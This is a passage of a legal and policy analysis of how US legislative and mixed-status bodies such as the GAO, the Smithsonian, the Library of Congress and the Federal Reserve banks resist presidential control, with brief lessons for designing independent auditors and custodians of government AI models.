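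A legislative auditor of AI would face the same problem. It could report that a government model had a hidden loyalty, but a statute requiring the president to shut down any model the auditor condemned would closely resemble the procedure in *Bowsher*.

### Legislators on the board

Congress tried a different method with the two main airports near Washington. In 1986 it agreed to lease them to a regional authority that Virginia and the District of Columbia had created. As a condition, it required a board of review of nine members of Congress, who could veto the authority's budget, bonds and plans for the airports. Officially, they sat as individuals representing the airports' users, and the authority's directors appointed them from lists that congressional leaders supplied.

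The Supreme Court rejected the arrangement by six votes to three in *Metropolitan Washington Airports Authority v. Citizens for the Abatement of Aircraft Noise* (1991). Stevens, this time writing for the majority, treated the nine as agents of Congress whatever their formal title. He reasoned that Congress's agents could not hold the veto if it was an executive power, and that if it was a legislative power, Congress had to use it by passing a law. White objected in dissent that the Court had never before used the separation of powers to strike down a body created under state law. Congress then replaced the veto with a power to make recommendations and delay decisions, which a federal appeals court also struck down in 1994.

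The case rules out a custody design in which congressional leaders hold some of the digital keys needed to run an AI model. By refusing to use their keys, they would block a decision of the executive branch, much as the airport board's veto blocked the authority. Moving the keys to a regional body would not necessarily help, because the airports authority was not a federal agency either.

### A pause that survived

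One of the GAO's existing tasks comes close to letting it stop executive action. A company that loses a competition for a federal contract can protest to the GAO. Under a 1984 law, the contracting agency must then normally hold off on the contract until the GAO gives its view. The agency can go ahead anyway if it finds urgent and compelling reasons, and the GAO's conclusion is only a recommendation.

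The Reagan administration at first told agencies to disregard the pause, arguing that a legislative official could not control executive decisions. Federal appeals courts upheld the arrangement after *Bowsher*. The statute, rather than an order by the Comptroller General, imposes the pause, and the executive branch can end it.

A similar rule might give an AI auditor some power. Congress could require every department to wait a fixed period before using a new government model, so that auditors had time to test it. If a department skipped the wait, the responsible official would have to give Congress written reasons. A determined president would still skip it, but would have to do so on the record, and an official with doubts would have a lawful reason to wait. For military models, even a short delay might conflict with the president's command of the armed forces.

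### Access to records

The Comptroller General needs agency records to produce reliable reports, and may by statute demand them from federal agencies and, after giving notice, sue an agency that refuses. The Comptroller General cannot compel records about activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, an exception that could cover much of a secret AI project. The president or the budget director can also block a suit over certain internal deliberations and law enforcement files by certifying that disclosure would seriously impair the government's work.

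The GAO lost its best-known lawsuit, *Walker v. Cheney*. In 2001 two Democratic congressmen asked the office to look into an energy policy task force led by Vice President Dick Cheney, who refused to hand over records of whom the group had met. David Walker, then Comptroller General, sued in February 2002. A federal district judge dismissed the case that December without deciding whether the GAO had a right to the records. The judge found that Walker had suffered no personal injury of the kind federal courts require. He also noted that neither house of Congress nor any committee had issued a subpoena or authorized the suit. Walker did not appeal.

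A single trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts, and a suit backed by a house of Congress might fare better. Congress restated the Comptroller General's right to sue in a 2017 law, but a statute cannot by itself remove the constitutional requirement of an injury. For an AI auditor, already having a copy of each model and its training records is therefore more valuable than a right to demand them later, because the auditor would not need to ask a court for them.

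The GAO's place in the legislative branch has protected its own premises better. In May 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting initiative, tried to assign a team to the GAO. The office refused, saying it was not part of the executive branch.

### Findings on withheld money

The GAO's sharpest conflict with recent presidents concerns impoundment, the withholding of money that Congress has appropriated. Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, a president who wants to cancel spending must ask Congress. The president may withhold the money for 45 days of session while Congress considers the request, but must release it if Congress does not agree. The Comptroller General tells Congress when an agency breaks these rules.

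In January 2020, during Trump's first impeachment, the GAO found that the White House budget office had illegally withheld $214 million in military aid to Ukraine. The administration had already released the money by then. The finding informed the impeachment debate but had no legal effect of its own. Political rather than judicial review has settled most disputes over spending law, according to Brookings' *GAO's role in appropriations oversight*.

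The conflict grew after Trump returned to office. Gene Dodaro, Walker's successor, told a Senate hearing on the 2026 budget that the GAO had opened 39 impoundment investigations and that the White House budget office was not cooperating, according to Senator Patty Murray's *Top Watchdog Says It's Opened 39 Impoundment Investigations*. In September 2026 the GAO found that Trump had illegally canceled $810 million through a "pocket rescission", in which the president asks Congress to cancel spending so late in the budget year that the money expires before the waiting period ends.

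Russell Vought, the White House budget director, responded that the GAO had become "hyper partisan" and that its legal views depended on whether a Democrat was president. The record gives only limited support for this claim. In 2021 the GAO accepted President Biden's pause in spending on the border wall as a permissible delay, which angered Republicans. But in 2014 it found that the Obama administration had broken the law by transferring five Taliban prisoners from Guantánamo Bay without giving Congress proper notice.

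The administration's stronger reply is that a legislative agency has no authority over the executive branch. *Bowsher* supports this if it means that departments need not obey a GAO opinion. Congress need not follow the GAO either. In May 2025 the Senate used a fast procedure for canceling regulations when it voted to overturn federal waivers for California's vehicle emission rules, even though the GAO had concluded that the waivers were not regulations.

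### The power to sue over withheld money

The 1974 act gives the Comptroller General one way to force an agency to release the money, which is to sue. Comptroller General Elmer Staats sued in 1975 over housing funds, but the administration released them before the court ruled on whether he had the power to sue. No Comptroller General has sued under the act since, although members of both parties have recently urged the GAO to do so, as Rosenberg (2026) reported in *Trump Nominates a Loyalist to Key Watchdog Role*.

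The GAO's power to sue has become more important since September 2025, when the Supreme Court let the administration withhold foreign aid while a case continued. The majority thought the 1974 act probably barred the aid groups' lawsuit. Rosenberg notes that this suggests only the GAO may be able to sue over violations of the act.

Yet the GAO may not be able to sue either. In *Buckley* the Court treated the discretion to bring a lawsuit as executive, and under *Bowsher* the Comptroller General cannot hold executive power. Burger listed impoundment suits among the office's existing duties but did not decide whether they were valid. The GAO's lawyers could reasonably argue that *Buckley* concerned suits against citizens who broke election law, whereas an impoundment suit defends Congress's own power over spending. If that argument failed, the act might have no one left to enforce it in court,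 which may help explain why the office has hesitated to sue.

Some reformers want the GAO to stop enforcing the 1974 act for Congress and give up its authority to sue, so that the Comptroller General can avoid unnecessary political conflict. *A Strong GAO is Essential to Fiscal Responsibility* responds that some conflict is part of the job. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Congress Should Prioritize the Comptroller General Nomination and Reform GAO* reports that opposition from the administration and some Republicans arises largely from duties that Congress itself assigned to the office. An auditor of AI models would face the same kind of opposition if it found something that a president did not want Congress to know.

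### The succession of 2025–26

Dodaro's 15-year term ended on December 29, 2025. In most federal agencies, a statute lets the president choose a temporary head from among certain officials, but CREW's *The changing of GAO’s guard* explains that it does not apply to the GAO. If the deputy's post is also empty, the Comptroller General designates a member of staff to take over. Orice Williams Brown, the office's chief operating officer, became acting head with the full powers of the post. By March 2026 she was presenting the office's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* to a House subcommittee.

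This rule lets Congress safely wait to fill the post. Acting heads ran the office for more than two years before Walker's appointment in 1998, and again before Dodaro's in 2010. Matthew Lawrence, a law professor at Emory University, saw the new vacancy as a chance for Congress either to reassert itself or to retreat further. In *Is the GAO the Next Battlefield* (2026), he advised members to prepare countermeasures in case the president forced the issue, including records requests and lawsuits that a few of them could bring without their leaders' approval. He also discussed a lawsuit claiming that the GAO is an executive agency. If a court accepted this claim, its ruling would undermine the basis of the office's independence.

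Ten months passed without a nomination. On November 11, days after Republicans lost the midterm elections, Republican staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee asked some Democratic offices to suggest candidates by eight o'clock the next morning. Senator Rand Paul, the committee's chair, then scheduled a hearing for a Comptroller General but did not name the person. The statutory commission had not convened, according to Krawzak (2026) in *Bipartisan process for picking GAO chief breaks down*.

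Paul defended the haste by saying that Democrats had known about the vacancy for months and that under Obama each party had simply sent in its own list. He was right about the separate lists, which the parties had also used under Clinton. But in both cases the commission had first spent months or years searching, and before 2010 it interviewed some 20 people. Clinton chose Walker, whose name was on both parties' lists as well as his own. Dodaro also had support from commission members of both parties.

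On November 16 Trump nominated Eric Ueland, Vought's deputy director for management at the White House budget office. Krawzak's *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO* (2026) describes this as an unprecedented choice for the legislative agency. Ueland knows Congress well, having directed the Republican staff of the Senate Budget Committee and served as chief of staff to a Senate majority leader before working in Trump's first administration.

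At the hearing on November 19, Ueland told senators "I'm not here as a plant" and said he had hardly discussed the job with Vought (Heckman and Newhouse, *‘I’m not here as a plant,’* 2026). Senator John Curtis, a Utah Republican who had worried that the choice was too partisan, announced a few days later that he would vote yes. Curtis said Ueland had given him clear commitments to protect the office's independence, and that he would use his oversight powers to hold Ueland to them (Talking Points Memo, *Curtis Is Convinced Vought’s Top Deputy Will Uphold GAO’s ‘Independence’*, 2026).

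Critics doubt that anyone in Ueland's position could keep such a promise. Senator Patty Murray accused him of organizing Trump's mass dismissals of federal staff and called giving him a 15-year term "lunacy." Democratic leaders compared the nomination to putting a fox in a henhouse. Cerin Lindgrensavage of Protect Democracy argued in *A Senate committee just advanced Russ Vought’s deputy to be budget watchdog* (2026) that Ueland had firmly backed the administration's attempts to take over Congress's spending power.

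A promise to a senator is not legally binding, and Curtis would have few ways to enforce it. A Comptroller General could drop impoundment cases, decline to sue or change the office's legal opinions, and none of this would clearly amount to neglect of duty. Trump could veto a resolution of removal until his term ends in January 2029, while Ueland's term would run to 2041. Either house or a spending committee could still order an investigation, but the Comptroller General would decide what the report concluded.

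The committee approved the nomination on December 1. The vote was 8 to 7 along party lines, according to the legal commentator Litman (2026). Senate Republicans hoped to confirm many nominees together before the end of the year, but Senator Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican from North Carolina, barred Ueland from that group, as Heckman (2026) reported in *Trump’s GAO pick advanced by committee*. In November Tillis had doubted that Ueland could withstand pressure from the people who had chosen him. On December 2 he said instead that he objected to the White House's decision to bypass the commission rather than to Ueland, according to a HuffPost report quoted in Political Wire's *Thom Tillis Confirms He’ll Keep Blocking Nominee* (2026).

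As of early December the full Senate had not voted. It could still confirm Ueland in a separate vote, but floor time is scarce, and his nomination will lapse if the Senate does not act before the new Congress begins in January. Trump would then need the consent of a Democratic Senate for Ueland or anyone else. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, has committed his party to a "bipartisan process" for the choice (Heckman 2026, *Trump’s pick to run GAO faces confirmation hurdles in lame-duck Congress*). So far the nomination has been held up by one senator's objection and the calendar, not by the law's provision for a commission.

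### Appointment by Congress alone

Congress could take the nomination of the Comptroller General away from the president. Members have proposed this since the 1970s, when Representative Jack Brooks and Senator Lee Metcalf introduced bills to let Congress make the appointment. The White House objected that the office still performed some executive tasks, which only a properly appointed officer could carry out. The compromise was the commission of 1980. In 1986 the Court held in *Bowsher* that the Comptroller General could not have executive tasks, which removed most of the reason for the president's role.

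Representative Dan Burton, a Republican, made that argument in 1998 when he proposed turning the commission from an adviser into the appointing body. Representative Ray LaHood, another Republican, introduced a bill for congressional appointment in 2005, as did Representative Ed Case, a Democrat, in December 2025. None of these bills became law. In 2023 Congress did take over the appointment of the Architect of the Capitol, who looks after its buildings. In June 2026 the House passed a bill to do the same for the Government Publishing Office and the Library of Congress, but not for the GAO. The president's power over appointments at the Library is the subject of a separate dispute.

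Congress could probably lawfully appoint an official who only investigates and reports, since *Buckley* allows it to choose people for that work. Congressional appointment would also make the GAO's power to sue even harder to defend, because the Court held in *Buckley* that congressional appointees could not bring enforcement suits. Congress might accept losing that power, since the office has never won an impoundment case in court and its reports are useful every year.

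The voting rule would matter as much as who does the appointing. When one party controls both houses, it fills six of the commission's ten seats, so if a simple majority could appoint, that party could install a loyalist for 15 years. When control is split, each party has five seats and neither can act alone. Requiring seven votes would mean that an appointment needed support from both parties in either case. This could lead to long vacancies, though the GAO has so far managed well during them under acting heads from its own staff. The president could also veto any such bill.

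## Who controls bodies of mixed status such as the Library of Congress and the Smithsonian?

The Smithsonian Institution and the Library of Congress are harder to classify than the GAO, which is in the legislative branch and does not execute the law. The Smithsonian, which runs museums, research centers and the National Zoo, began with a private gift. Its board includes the Chief Justice, the vice president and members of Congress. The Library of Congress serves Congress, but the president appoints its head, and one of its offices administers copyright law.

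President Trump has tried to bring the Library of Congress and the Smithsonian under his direction since 2025. He had no power to dismiss anyone at the Smithsonian, so he relied on public criticism, funding and pressure on the board. He lawfully dismissed the head of the Library, and the courts are still considering whether he could also replace the official in charge of copyright.

### A private gift with public trustees

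James Smithson, an English chemist who had never visited the United States, died in 1829. He left his fortune to a nephew. If the nephew died without children, the money was to go to the United States to found an institution in Washington for the increase and diffusion of knowledge. The nephew died childless in 1835. Some senators argued that Congress had no power to accept such a gift, but Congress accepted it in 1836, received about half a million dollars, and then debated for ten years what to build.

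The founding act of 1846 treated the money as a permanent loan to the Treasury, which pays interest on it. The United States holds the fund as a trustee and may use it only for the purpose in Smithson's will. Congress gave the management to a Board of Regents, which now has 17 members:

- the Chief Justice and the vice president, who belong to it because of their offices
- three senators, whom the president of the Senate appoints, and three representatives, whom the Speaker appoints
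- nine citizens, whom Congress appoints by joint resolution for six-year terms

The Regents elect a chancellor from among themselves, by custom the Chief Justice, so John Roberts, who wrote the majority opinion in *Slaughter*, also heads the Smithsonian's board. The Regents appoint the Secretary, who runs the institution, and can dismiss the Secretary whenever they think the institution's interests require it. The museum directors answer to the Secretary.

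The president has little formal power over the Smithsonian. The vice president has one of the 17 votes on its Board of Regents. The president can veto the appointment of a new citizen Regent, but cannot choose or dismiss one.

The president has more influence over money. Congress provides somewhat more than 60 percent of the Smithsonian's budget, and the rest comes from donors, grants, investments and businesses such as the museum shops. Most of the staff are federal employees with civil-service status, while the others work for the trust, which pays them from its own funds under its own rules. The White House budget office can cut the Smithsonian's budget request, but not the GAO's. When federal funding lapsed in the autumn of 2025, the museums closed for weeks despite their private income.

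### How courts have classed the Smithsonian

Courts have answered the question differently for different statutes. In 1977 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, treated the Smithsonian as a federal agency under the law that governs injury claims against the government.

Twenty years later, in *Dong v. Smithsonian Institution* (1997), the same court held that the Smithsonian was not an agency under the Privacy Act. Margaret Dong, who worked at the Hirshhorn Museum, the Smithsonian's museum of modern art, sued because her superiors had questioned other people about a work trip before asking her. A trial court awarded her damages, but the appeals court reversed, finding that the Smithsonian fit neither part of the act's definition of an agency that might have covered it. The Smithsonian was not an "authority" of the government, because it made no binding rules and issued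 no orders to the public. It was also not an establishment in the executive branch, because the president did not control its board, on which legislators and congressional appointees held 15 of the 17 seats.

In a later case, the artist Julian Raven sued the National Portrait Gallery and its director, Kim Sajet, after Sajet declined to show his large painting of Trump, then a candidate. In 2018 a federal judge dismissed the suit, reasoning that a Smithsonian museum's choice of pictures is the government's own speech, which the First Amendment does not restrict. A president who claims the right to decide what the government says might cite that ruling, but the judge had to decide only whether the Smithsonian was public or private, not whether the president or the Regents should direct a public museum.

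*Dong* fits well with what Roberts wrote in *Slaughter* about agencies that hold no part of the executive power. It does not settle whether the Smithsonian's work is executive, because the judges were interpreting a privacy statute, and a body can do executive work without regulating anyone, as Myers's post office did. But a court that called the work executive would have to explain how six members of Congress could sit on the Smithsonian's board. The 1991 airports case would put their votes in serious doubt, so the president's lawyers would be challenging the institution's whole design as well as one person's job security.

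### The White House and the museums

In March 2025 Trump signed an executive order against what he called "improper ideology" at the Smithsonian. He could not simply instruct the museums, so the order directed Vice President JD Vance, who is a Regent, to press for changes from inside the board and to work with congressional leaders on appointing citizen Regents who supported the order. The order also sought to stop federal funding of exhibits that, in the administration's view, divided Americans by race.

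On May 30 Trump announced on social media that he was dismissing Sajet, whom he called highly partisan. Sajet kept coming to work. The Regents met on June 9 and declared that personnel decisions belonged to the Secretary, Lonnie Bunch, who had their support. They also told Bunch to set out what they expected of museum content, give directors time to correct any bias, and report back on progress and any necessary staff changes. Four days later Sajet resigned, saying that stepping aside was the best way to serve the institution.

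The Regents defended their authority but accepted part of the president's complaint. A board has to weigh one director's job against the interests of the whole institution, including its federal funding. Nothing in the 1846 act prevents the Regents from making concessions.

In August the White House announced its own review of eight museums. It asked for wall texts, exhibition plans and internal guidelines, and wanted the museums to start replacing "divisive" language within 120 days. Bunch replied that the Smithsonian would carry out its own review and share material. In December the White House complained that it had received too little and warned that federal funds would be available only for uses consistent with the 2025 order. The Smithsonian handed over more in January 2026.

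The legal basis for that warning was weak. Congress had attached no such condition to the money, and a president who withholds appropriated funds over policy comes into conflict with the impoundment law that the GAO monitors. But the Smithsonian would have had to risk a large part of its budget to test this in court.

The pressure's effect on the exhibits is difficult to measure. In July 2025 the National Museum of American History took down a label that mentioned Trump's two impeachments, then put up a revised version the next month after press reports. The Smithsonian denied that anyone in the administration had asked for the removal. Curators who expect trouble may also avoid a subject without being asked, which leaves no record.

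### The Smithsonian in late 2026

The dispute became more public on July 4, 2026, when the White House Domestic Policy Council published a report accusing the Smithsonian's leaders of "extreme political activism". Congress held contentious hearings later that month. Anthea Hartig, who directs the American history museum, told lawmakers that the report did not describe the museum's work fairly or accurately.

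On July 24 Trump ordered signs on the walkways outside that museum warning visitors that its account of history was inaccurate. ABC News' *Trump orders new signs outside Smithsonian saying some exhibits are inaccurate* (2026) reports that he chose the sidewalks because the National Park Service maintains them, and that he had no authority to change the exhibits or quickly fire the people responsible. In the same order, which appears in the Federal Register (2026), he also told the interior secretary, the budget director and two other senior officials to use every available authority over the Smithsonian, including conditions on funding and contracts. That instruction could matter more than the signs. In September the Interior Department threatened to end federal agencies' cooperation on exhibits and their funding.

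Bunch announced that month that he would retire at the end of the year. He had been Secretary since 2019 and had worked at the Smithsonian for nearly 40 years, so political pressure may not fully explain his decision. In November he was still defending the institution's work, and told ABC News that critics had "mischaracterized" the Smithsonian (*Outgoing Secretary Lonnie Bunch affirms Smithsonian's commitment to telling 'full' American story*, 2026). The Smithsonian also continued to choose its own directors. On December 3 it promoted Shanita Brackett, the acting head of its African American history museum, to the permanent post (NPR, *Under scrutiny, Smithsonian announces new director of African American museum*, 2026).

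The Smithsonian's legal form prevented Trump from dismissing Bunch or Sajet or rewriting a label by order, but he could still make their jobs harder, demand internal documents and threaten the budget. Sajet resigned two weeks after Trump announced he was firing her, and Bunch is due to retire at the end of 2026.

The Kennedy Center shows how much control a president can gain through the power of appointment, which he lacks over the Smithsonian's own board. Congress created the performing arts center as a bureau of the Smithsonian but gave it a separate board and let the president appoint most of the trustees. In February 2025 Trump dismissed trustees whom President Biden had appointed, and the reconstituted board elected Trump chairman. The board later voted to add his name to the building, but a federal judge ordered the signs removed.

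A president would need help from Congress to take over the Smithsonian's board in the same way. It would also take several years, because the citizen Regents' terms end at different times. The Democratic majorities that take office in January 2027 are unlikely to help. They could propose other Regents, but Trump could veto them. The board needs only eight members present to do business, so a few empty seats would not stop it from working.

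### The dismissal of the Librarian

The Library of Congress looks more like part of Congress. Congress founded it in 1800 and funds it through the legislative branch's budget. It includes the Congressional Research Service, which gives members confidential analysis. But the president appoints the Librarian, with the Senate's consent, for a ten-year term.

The statute sets no limits on dismissal, and both sides in the current litigation accept that the president can dismiss the Librarian at will. Andrew Jackson replaced a Whig Librarian with a Democrat in 1829, and Abraham Lincoln replaced that Democrat with a Republican. Later presidents mostly left Librarians alone. Blake Reid, a law professor, argues in *Slaughter, Cook, and Perlmutter* (2026) that the Library's independence has always depended on this political restraint, not on a legal rule.

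Trump dismissed the Librarian of Congress, Carla Hayden, on May 8, 2025. Her deputy, Robert Newlen, became acting Librarian under the Library's own regulations.

The next day the Copyright Office, a division of the Library, published an early version of a report on training AI models with copyrighted works. It concluded that some of this training was probably lawful as fair use, but that some probably required a license. Shira Perlmutter, who leads the office as Register of Copyrights, had prepared the report as part of her duty to advise Congress. On Saturday the White House personnel office emailed her that the president had ended her employment. Perlmutter alleges that Trump disliked her advice.

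On Monday two Justice Department officials arrived at the Library with a letter from the president naming Todd Blanche, then the Deputy Attorney General, as acting Librarian. They also had an email from Blanche naming one of them acting Register and the other acting Deputy Librarian. Library officials refused to recognize any of the three. Perlmutter's lawyers told the Supreme Court that six months later none of the three had carried out any duties there (Verrilli, Anders and colleagues, 2025, *Opposition to Application for a Stay*).

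### Why the case turned on the words "Executive agency"

The Librarian, not the president, appoints the Register, and an official who can appoint a subordinate can normally dismiss that subordinate unless a statute provides otherwise. The government therefore needed a Librarian who would dismiss Perlmutter, and needed one without waiting for Senate confirmation.

It relied on the Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998, which lets the president temporarily fill certain vacant posts that require Senate confirmation. Those eligible include officials whom the Senate has already confirmed for other posts, and Blanche met this condition. But the law covers only vacancies in an "Executive agency". The general definition of that term includes executive departments, government corporations and "independent establishments", and an independent establishment must be in the executive branch. The Library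 is plainly neither a department nor a government corporation, so the law could apply only if it was an independent establishment in the executive branch.

If it was, Blanche became acting Librarian and could dismiss Perlmutter by naming a replacement. If not, he had no authority at the Library and she was still Register.

A trial judge, Timothy Kelly, refused three times to protect Perlmutter while her case continued, because he thought temporarily losing her post was not the irreparable harm needed for an emergency order. In September 2025 the D.C. Circuit (2025) reversed that result by two votes to one and barred officials from interfering with her work during the appeal. Judge Florence Pan, joined by Judge Michelle Childs, explained that a dozen provisions in the same part of federal law list the Library separately from "Executive agency", which would be unnecessary if that term already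 included it. Pan added that a financial disclosure law expressly places the Library in the legislative branch, and that her court had read "Executive agency" to exclude the Library in a 2012 labor law case.

Solicitor General Sauer, who argues for the government in the Supreme Court, replied that lawmakers often repeat themselves to be safe. In *Application to Stay the Interlocutory Injunction*, he argued that the judges should have given "executive branch" its ordinary meaning, the branch that carries out the laws, which would include the Library because it carries out copyright law. He noted that the disclosure law's definition applies only within that law, and inferred that Congress makes special provision when it wants to treat the Library as legislative.

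A dozen repetitions are hard to attribute to caution, though a single one would prove little. The definition of "independent establishment" also counts against the government, because Congress added the GAO to it by name and then exempted the GAO from the vacancies law. Congress evidently knew how to include a legislative agency in the definition but did not include the Library. Even Judge Justin Walker, who dissented, did not dispute that Perlmutter was likely to win. He would have let the government keep her out of office in the meantime, because the Supreme Court had repeatedly allowed this for officials with executive power.

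### The constitutional argument

The government's constitutional case is stronger than its reading of the vacancies law. Sauer pointed out that the Register does much more than advise. She issues regulations with the Librarian's approval, decides applications for registration, and can seek fines from publishers who fail to deposit copies of their works. Her answers on certain legal questions bind the Copyright Royalty Board, which sets the price of some licenses, and she joins American delegations in talks with foreign governments. The president nominates the Librarian and the Senate confirms the choice, as the Constitution prescribes for executive officers, while each house of Congress chooses its own officers, such as the Speaker.

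Sauer added that Perlmutter's theory would undermine her own position. If the Library were legislative, much of the copyright system would be unlawful, because under *Bowsher* Congress cannot let its own agent execute the law. The Constitution lets the head of a department appoint an inferior officer such as the Register, but the Supreme Court has described a department as an entity in the executive branch, so a legislative Librarian could not validly have appointed Perlmutter. The D.C. Circuit had called the Library "undoubtedly" part of the executive branch in 2012, when it held that the Librarian was a department head who could appoint the royalty board's members.

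Verrilli and colleagues answered that the case was about how Congress had organized its Library, not about whether some of its functions were executive. The Library could be executive under the Constitution when it regulates copyright and still fall outside the vacancies law, because Congress can define a statutory term as it likes. Sauer conceded that Congress could have excluded the Library from the law, but denied that it had done so.

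That combination seems the most convincing account of the present law. It would mean that the president may control the Copyright Office, but only by nominating a new Librarian and winning the Senate's consent. Pan went further and suggested that the Register probably does not exercise substantial executive power. Her view was open to doubt even in 2025, and it has become harder to defend since *Slaughter*, which treated making rules and deciding cases inside an agency as executive.

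As a fallback, Sauer argued for the government that if the president cannot name an acting Librarian, the Constitution must let him dismiss the Register directly. Otherwise, he said, an official with executive power would answer to nobody, and the Senate could keep her in office by refusing to confirm a Librarian.

Two Democratic members of Congress, Joseph Morelle and Jamie Raskin, opposed this in a September 2026 brief to the appeals court. According to *Perlmutter v. Blanche*, the Constitutional Accountability Center's summary of the brief, they argued that presidents have no inherent power to dismiss officers they do not appoint, and that *Slaughter* concerned agency heads, whom presidents do appoint. Reid similarly argues that the Constitution expressly allows Congress to place a department head between the president and an inferior officer, so the government would need a new rule that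 goes well beyond *Slaughter*. Sauer's worry about the Senate is real, but the Constitution gives the Senate the same power over every principal officer, and a president whose nominee fails can nominate someone else.

### The order of June 30, 2026

In October 2025, the government asked the Supreme Court to suspend the ruling that kept Perlmutter in office. Howe reported in *Supreme Court defers decision* that the justices put off ruling on the request until they had decided *Slaughter* and *Cook*, although Thomas would have granted it at once.

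The Supreme Court refused the request on June 30, 2026, the day after those two decisions. The unsigned, two-sentence order was expressly "not a ruling on the merits", as Roll Call's *Supreme Court says Library of Congress official can stay in job* explains. Perlmutter could stay in her job, but the Court endorsed neither side's view of the Library.

The Court gave no reasons, but Reid guesses that the justices wanted to avoid an awkward choice. If they found that the Register held executive power inside a legislative body, they could either strip the Copyright Office of its executive work, which might disrupt copyright registration across the country, or leave the office as it was and weaken the rule they had just announced. Sotomayor had raised a similar choice with Sauer during the argument in *Slaughter*.

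The case then returned to the D.C. Circuit. Perlmutter filed her main brief on August 31, relying partly on *Cook*, the decision protecting a Federal Reserve governor, as Robertson (2026) reported in *US copyright chief urges DC Circuit to halt her attempted firing*. The administration answered that *Cook* did not entitle her to stay in office, according to Law360's *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal*. In the trial court, Kelly has asked both sides for further arguments on a final judgment.

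No court has finally decided whether the vacancies law covers the Library or whether a president may directly dismiss an officer whom someone else appointed. It is also unsettled whether a judge can reinstate a dismissed official. Sauer argues that the traditional remedy for an unlawful dismissal is back pay. Perlmutter's lawyers reply that she does not need to be reinstated, because no one with the authority to dismiss her has done so.

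Even if Perlmutter won on all these points, she might still lose her post, because the Senate could confirm a new Librarian, who could lawfully dismiss her the same day. A bill that the House passed in June 2026 would avoid the dispute by letting Congress choose the Librarian and the president choose the Register.

### When nobody is sure which branch a body belongs to

The Library's unclear status helped Perlmutter in the short run. The government had to win an argument about definitions before it could use its usual powers, and that took more than a year of litigation, which let her keep working. But the same uncertainty puts the rest of the Library at risk. The government argues that because the Library regulates copyright, the whole institution belongs to the executive branch, including the researchers who advise Congress in confidence. Reid warns that Hayden's dismissal leaves the Congressional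 Research Service exposed to the president, since the Librarian appoints its director.

An AI testing office inside a body that also licensed developers would run the same risk, because a president who controlled the parent body could choose the testers' superior. Congress could reduce the risk by giving the office a separate head, budget and line of succession.

The uncertainty can also hurt ordinary people. Sauer told the Supreme Court that litigants had begun to challenge the Copyright Office's actions as void because Perlmutter was no longer lawfully in charge, and that lawyers had raised doubts about new copyright registrations. If the Library had accepted Blanche, the other side could have challenged his actions in the same way, because the vacancies law gives no legal effect to certain acts of an official who holds a post in violation of it.

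A disputed succession would be much more dangerous at a body that guarded the weights of an AI model than at the Library of Congress. On May 12, 2025, career staff at the Library had to decide which of two acting Librarians to obey, and they had time to consult lawyers and wait for a judge. A court can later confirm or cancel a copyright registration, but it cannot reliably recover a model once someone has copied it. The statute for such a custodian should name the acting head in advance, state whether the vacancies law applies, and require staff to release nothing while two people claim the post.

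## How do the Federal Reserve's regional banks hold public power in private hands?

The Federal Reserve is so far the only exception to the rule that presidents may dismiss the heads of executive agencies at will, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). It is also partly private, because commercial banks own its 12 regional Reserve Banks. Reserve Bank presidents cast five of the 12 votes on national interest rates, although the White House does not choose them and the Senate does not confirm them.

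A Board of Governors in Washington supervises the system. The president appoints its seven members, with the Senate's consent, for staggered 14-year terms, and may dismiss them only for cause. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), five Supreme Court justices upheld that protection, partly because so much of the system is private. But the private banks answer to the Board, so a White House that controlled the Board could influence them too.

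### Owners with few rights

Every nationally chartered bank must join the Federal Reserve System, and state-chartered banks may. A member subscribes to stock in its regional Reserve Bank equal to 6 percent of the member's capital and surplus, and pays for half of it at once. It cannot sell the stock or borrow against it. The law caps the yearly dividend at 6 percent, and large banks often receive less. Most of what a Reserve Bank earns beyond its costs and dividends goes to the Treasury. If Congress dissolved a Reserve Bank, any remaining surplus would also go to the Treasury.

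Members do elect most of the directors. Each Reserve Bank has nine, in three classes.

| Class | Who chooses the three directors | Whom they represent | Do they vote on the bank's president? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Member banks | Member banks | No, since 2010 |
| B | Member banks | The public | Yes |
| C | The Board of Governors | The public | Yes |

Each member bank has one vote, however much stock it holds. Members vote in groups by size, so the largest banks cannot fill every seat. Directors in classes B and C may not work for a bank, and class C directors may not own bank stock either. The Board of Governors picks the chair from class C.

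Class A directors used to help choose the bank's president. This looked bad during the 2008 financial crisis, when Reserve Banks were lending to firms whose executives sat on their boards. Jamie Dimon, for example, was a director of the New York bank while he headed JPMorgan Chase. Congress ended class A directors' vote on the president in 2010. The six other directors now appoint the president for five years, subject to the Board of Governors' approval. Member banks elect three of the six and the Board chooses the other three, so neither side can outvote the other.

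The Federal Open Market Committee, which consists of the seven governors and five of the bank presidents, votes on interest rates. The president of the New York bank always has a vote, and the other 11 take turns in the remaining four seats. In late 2025 the bank presidents resisted rate cuts more than Trump's appointees on the Board did (Ma, 2025, *The Fed just ‘Trump-proofed’ itself with a unanimous move*). Trump was demanding steep cuts, so it mattered to the White House who held those five votes.

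### From the White House to the banks

The Board of Governors can dismiss the head of a Reserve Bank, but the president of the United States cannot do so directly. Justice Thomas, dissenting in *Cook*, listed the powers Congress gave the Board in 1913, which include suspending or removing the banks' officers and directors and liquidating a bank. The statute requires the Board to send the officer and the bank its reason for removal in writing, but does not say what counts as a good reason. In 2019 the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Board may remove Reserve Bank presidents at will.

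A White House that wanted control of interest rates could therefore proceed in steps:

1. It would need four of the seven seats on the Board, through vacancies or dismissals.
2. Those four governors could remove bank presidents, or refuse to approve them for another term.
3. They could also fill class C seats as these came open. The Board's choices would then cast half the votes on each new bank president, and the Board would still have to approve the result.
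4. On the Open Market Committee, four governors would need three of the five voting bank presidents for a majority of seven.

On the Federal Open Market Committee, the Board's seven governors outnumber the five voting regional bank presidents, so a united Board could win any vote without them. The Board also sets some rates without the committee, including the interest rate that banks earn on their reserves, one of the main tools of monetary policy.

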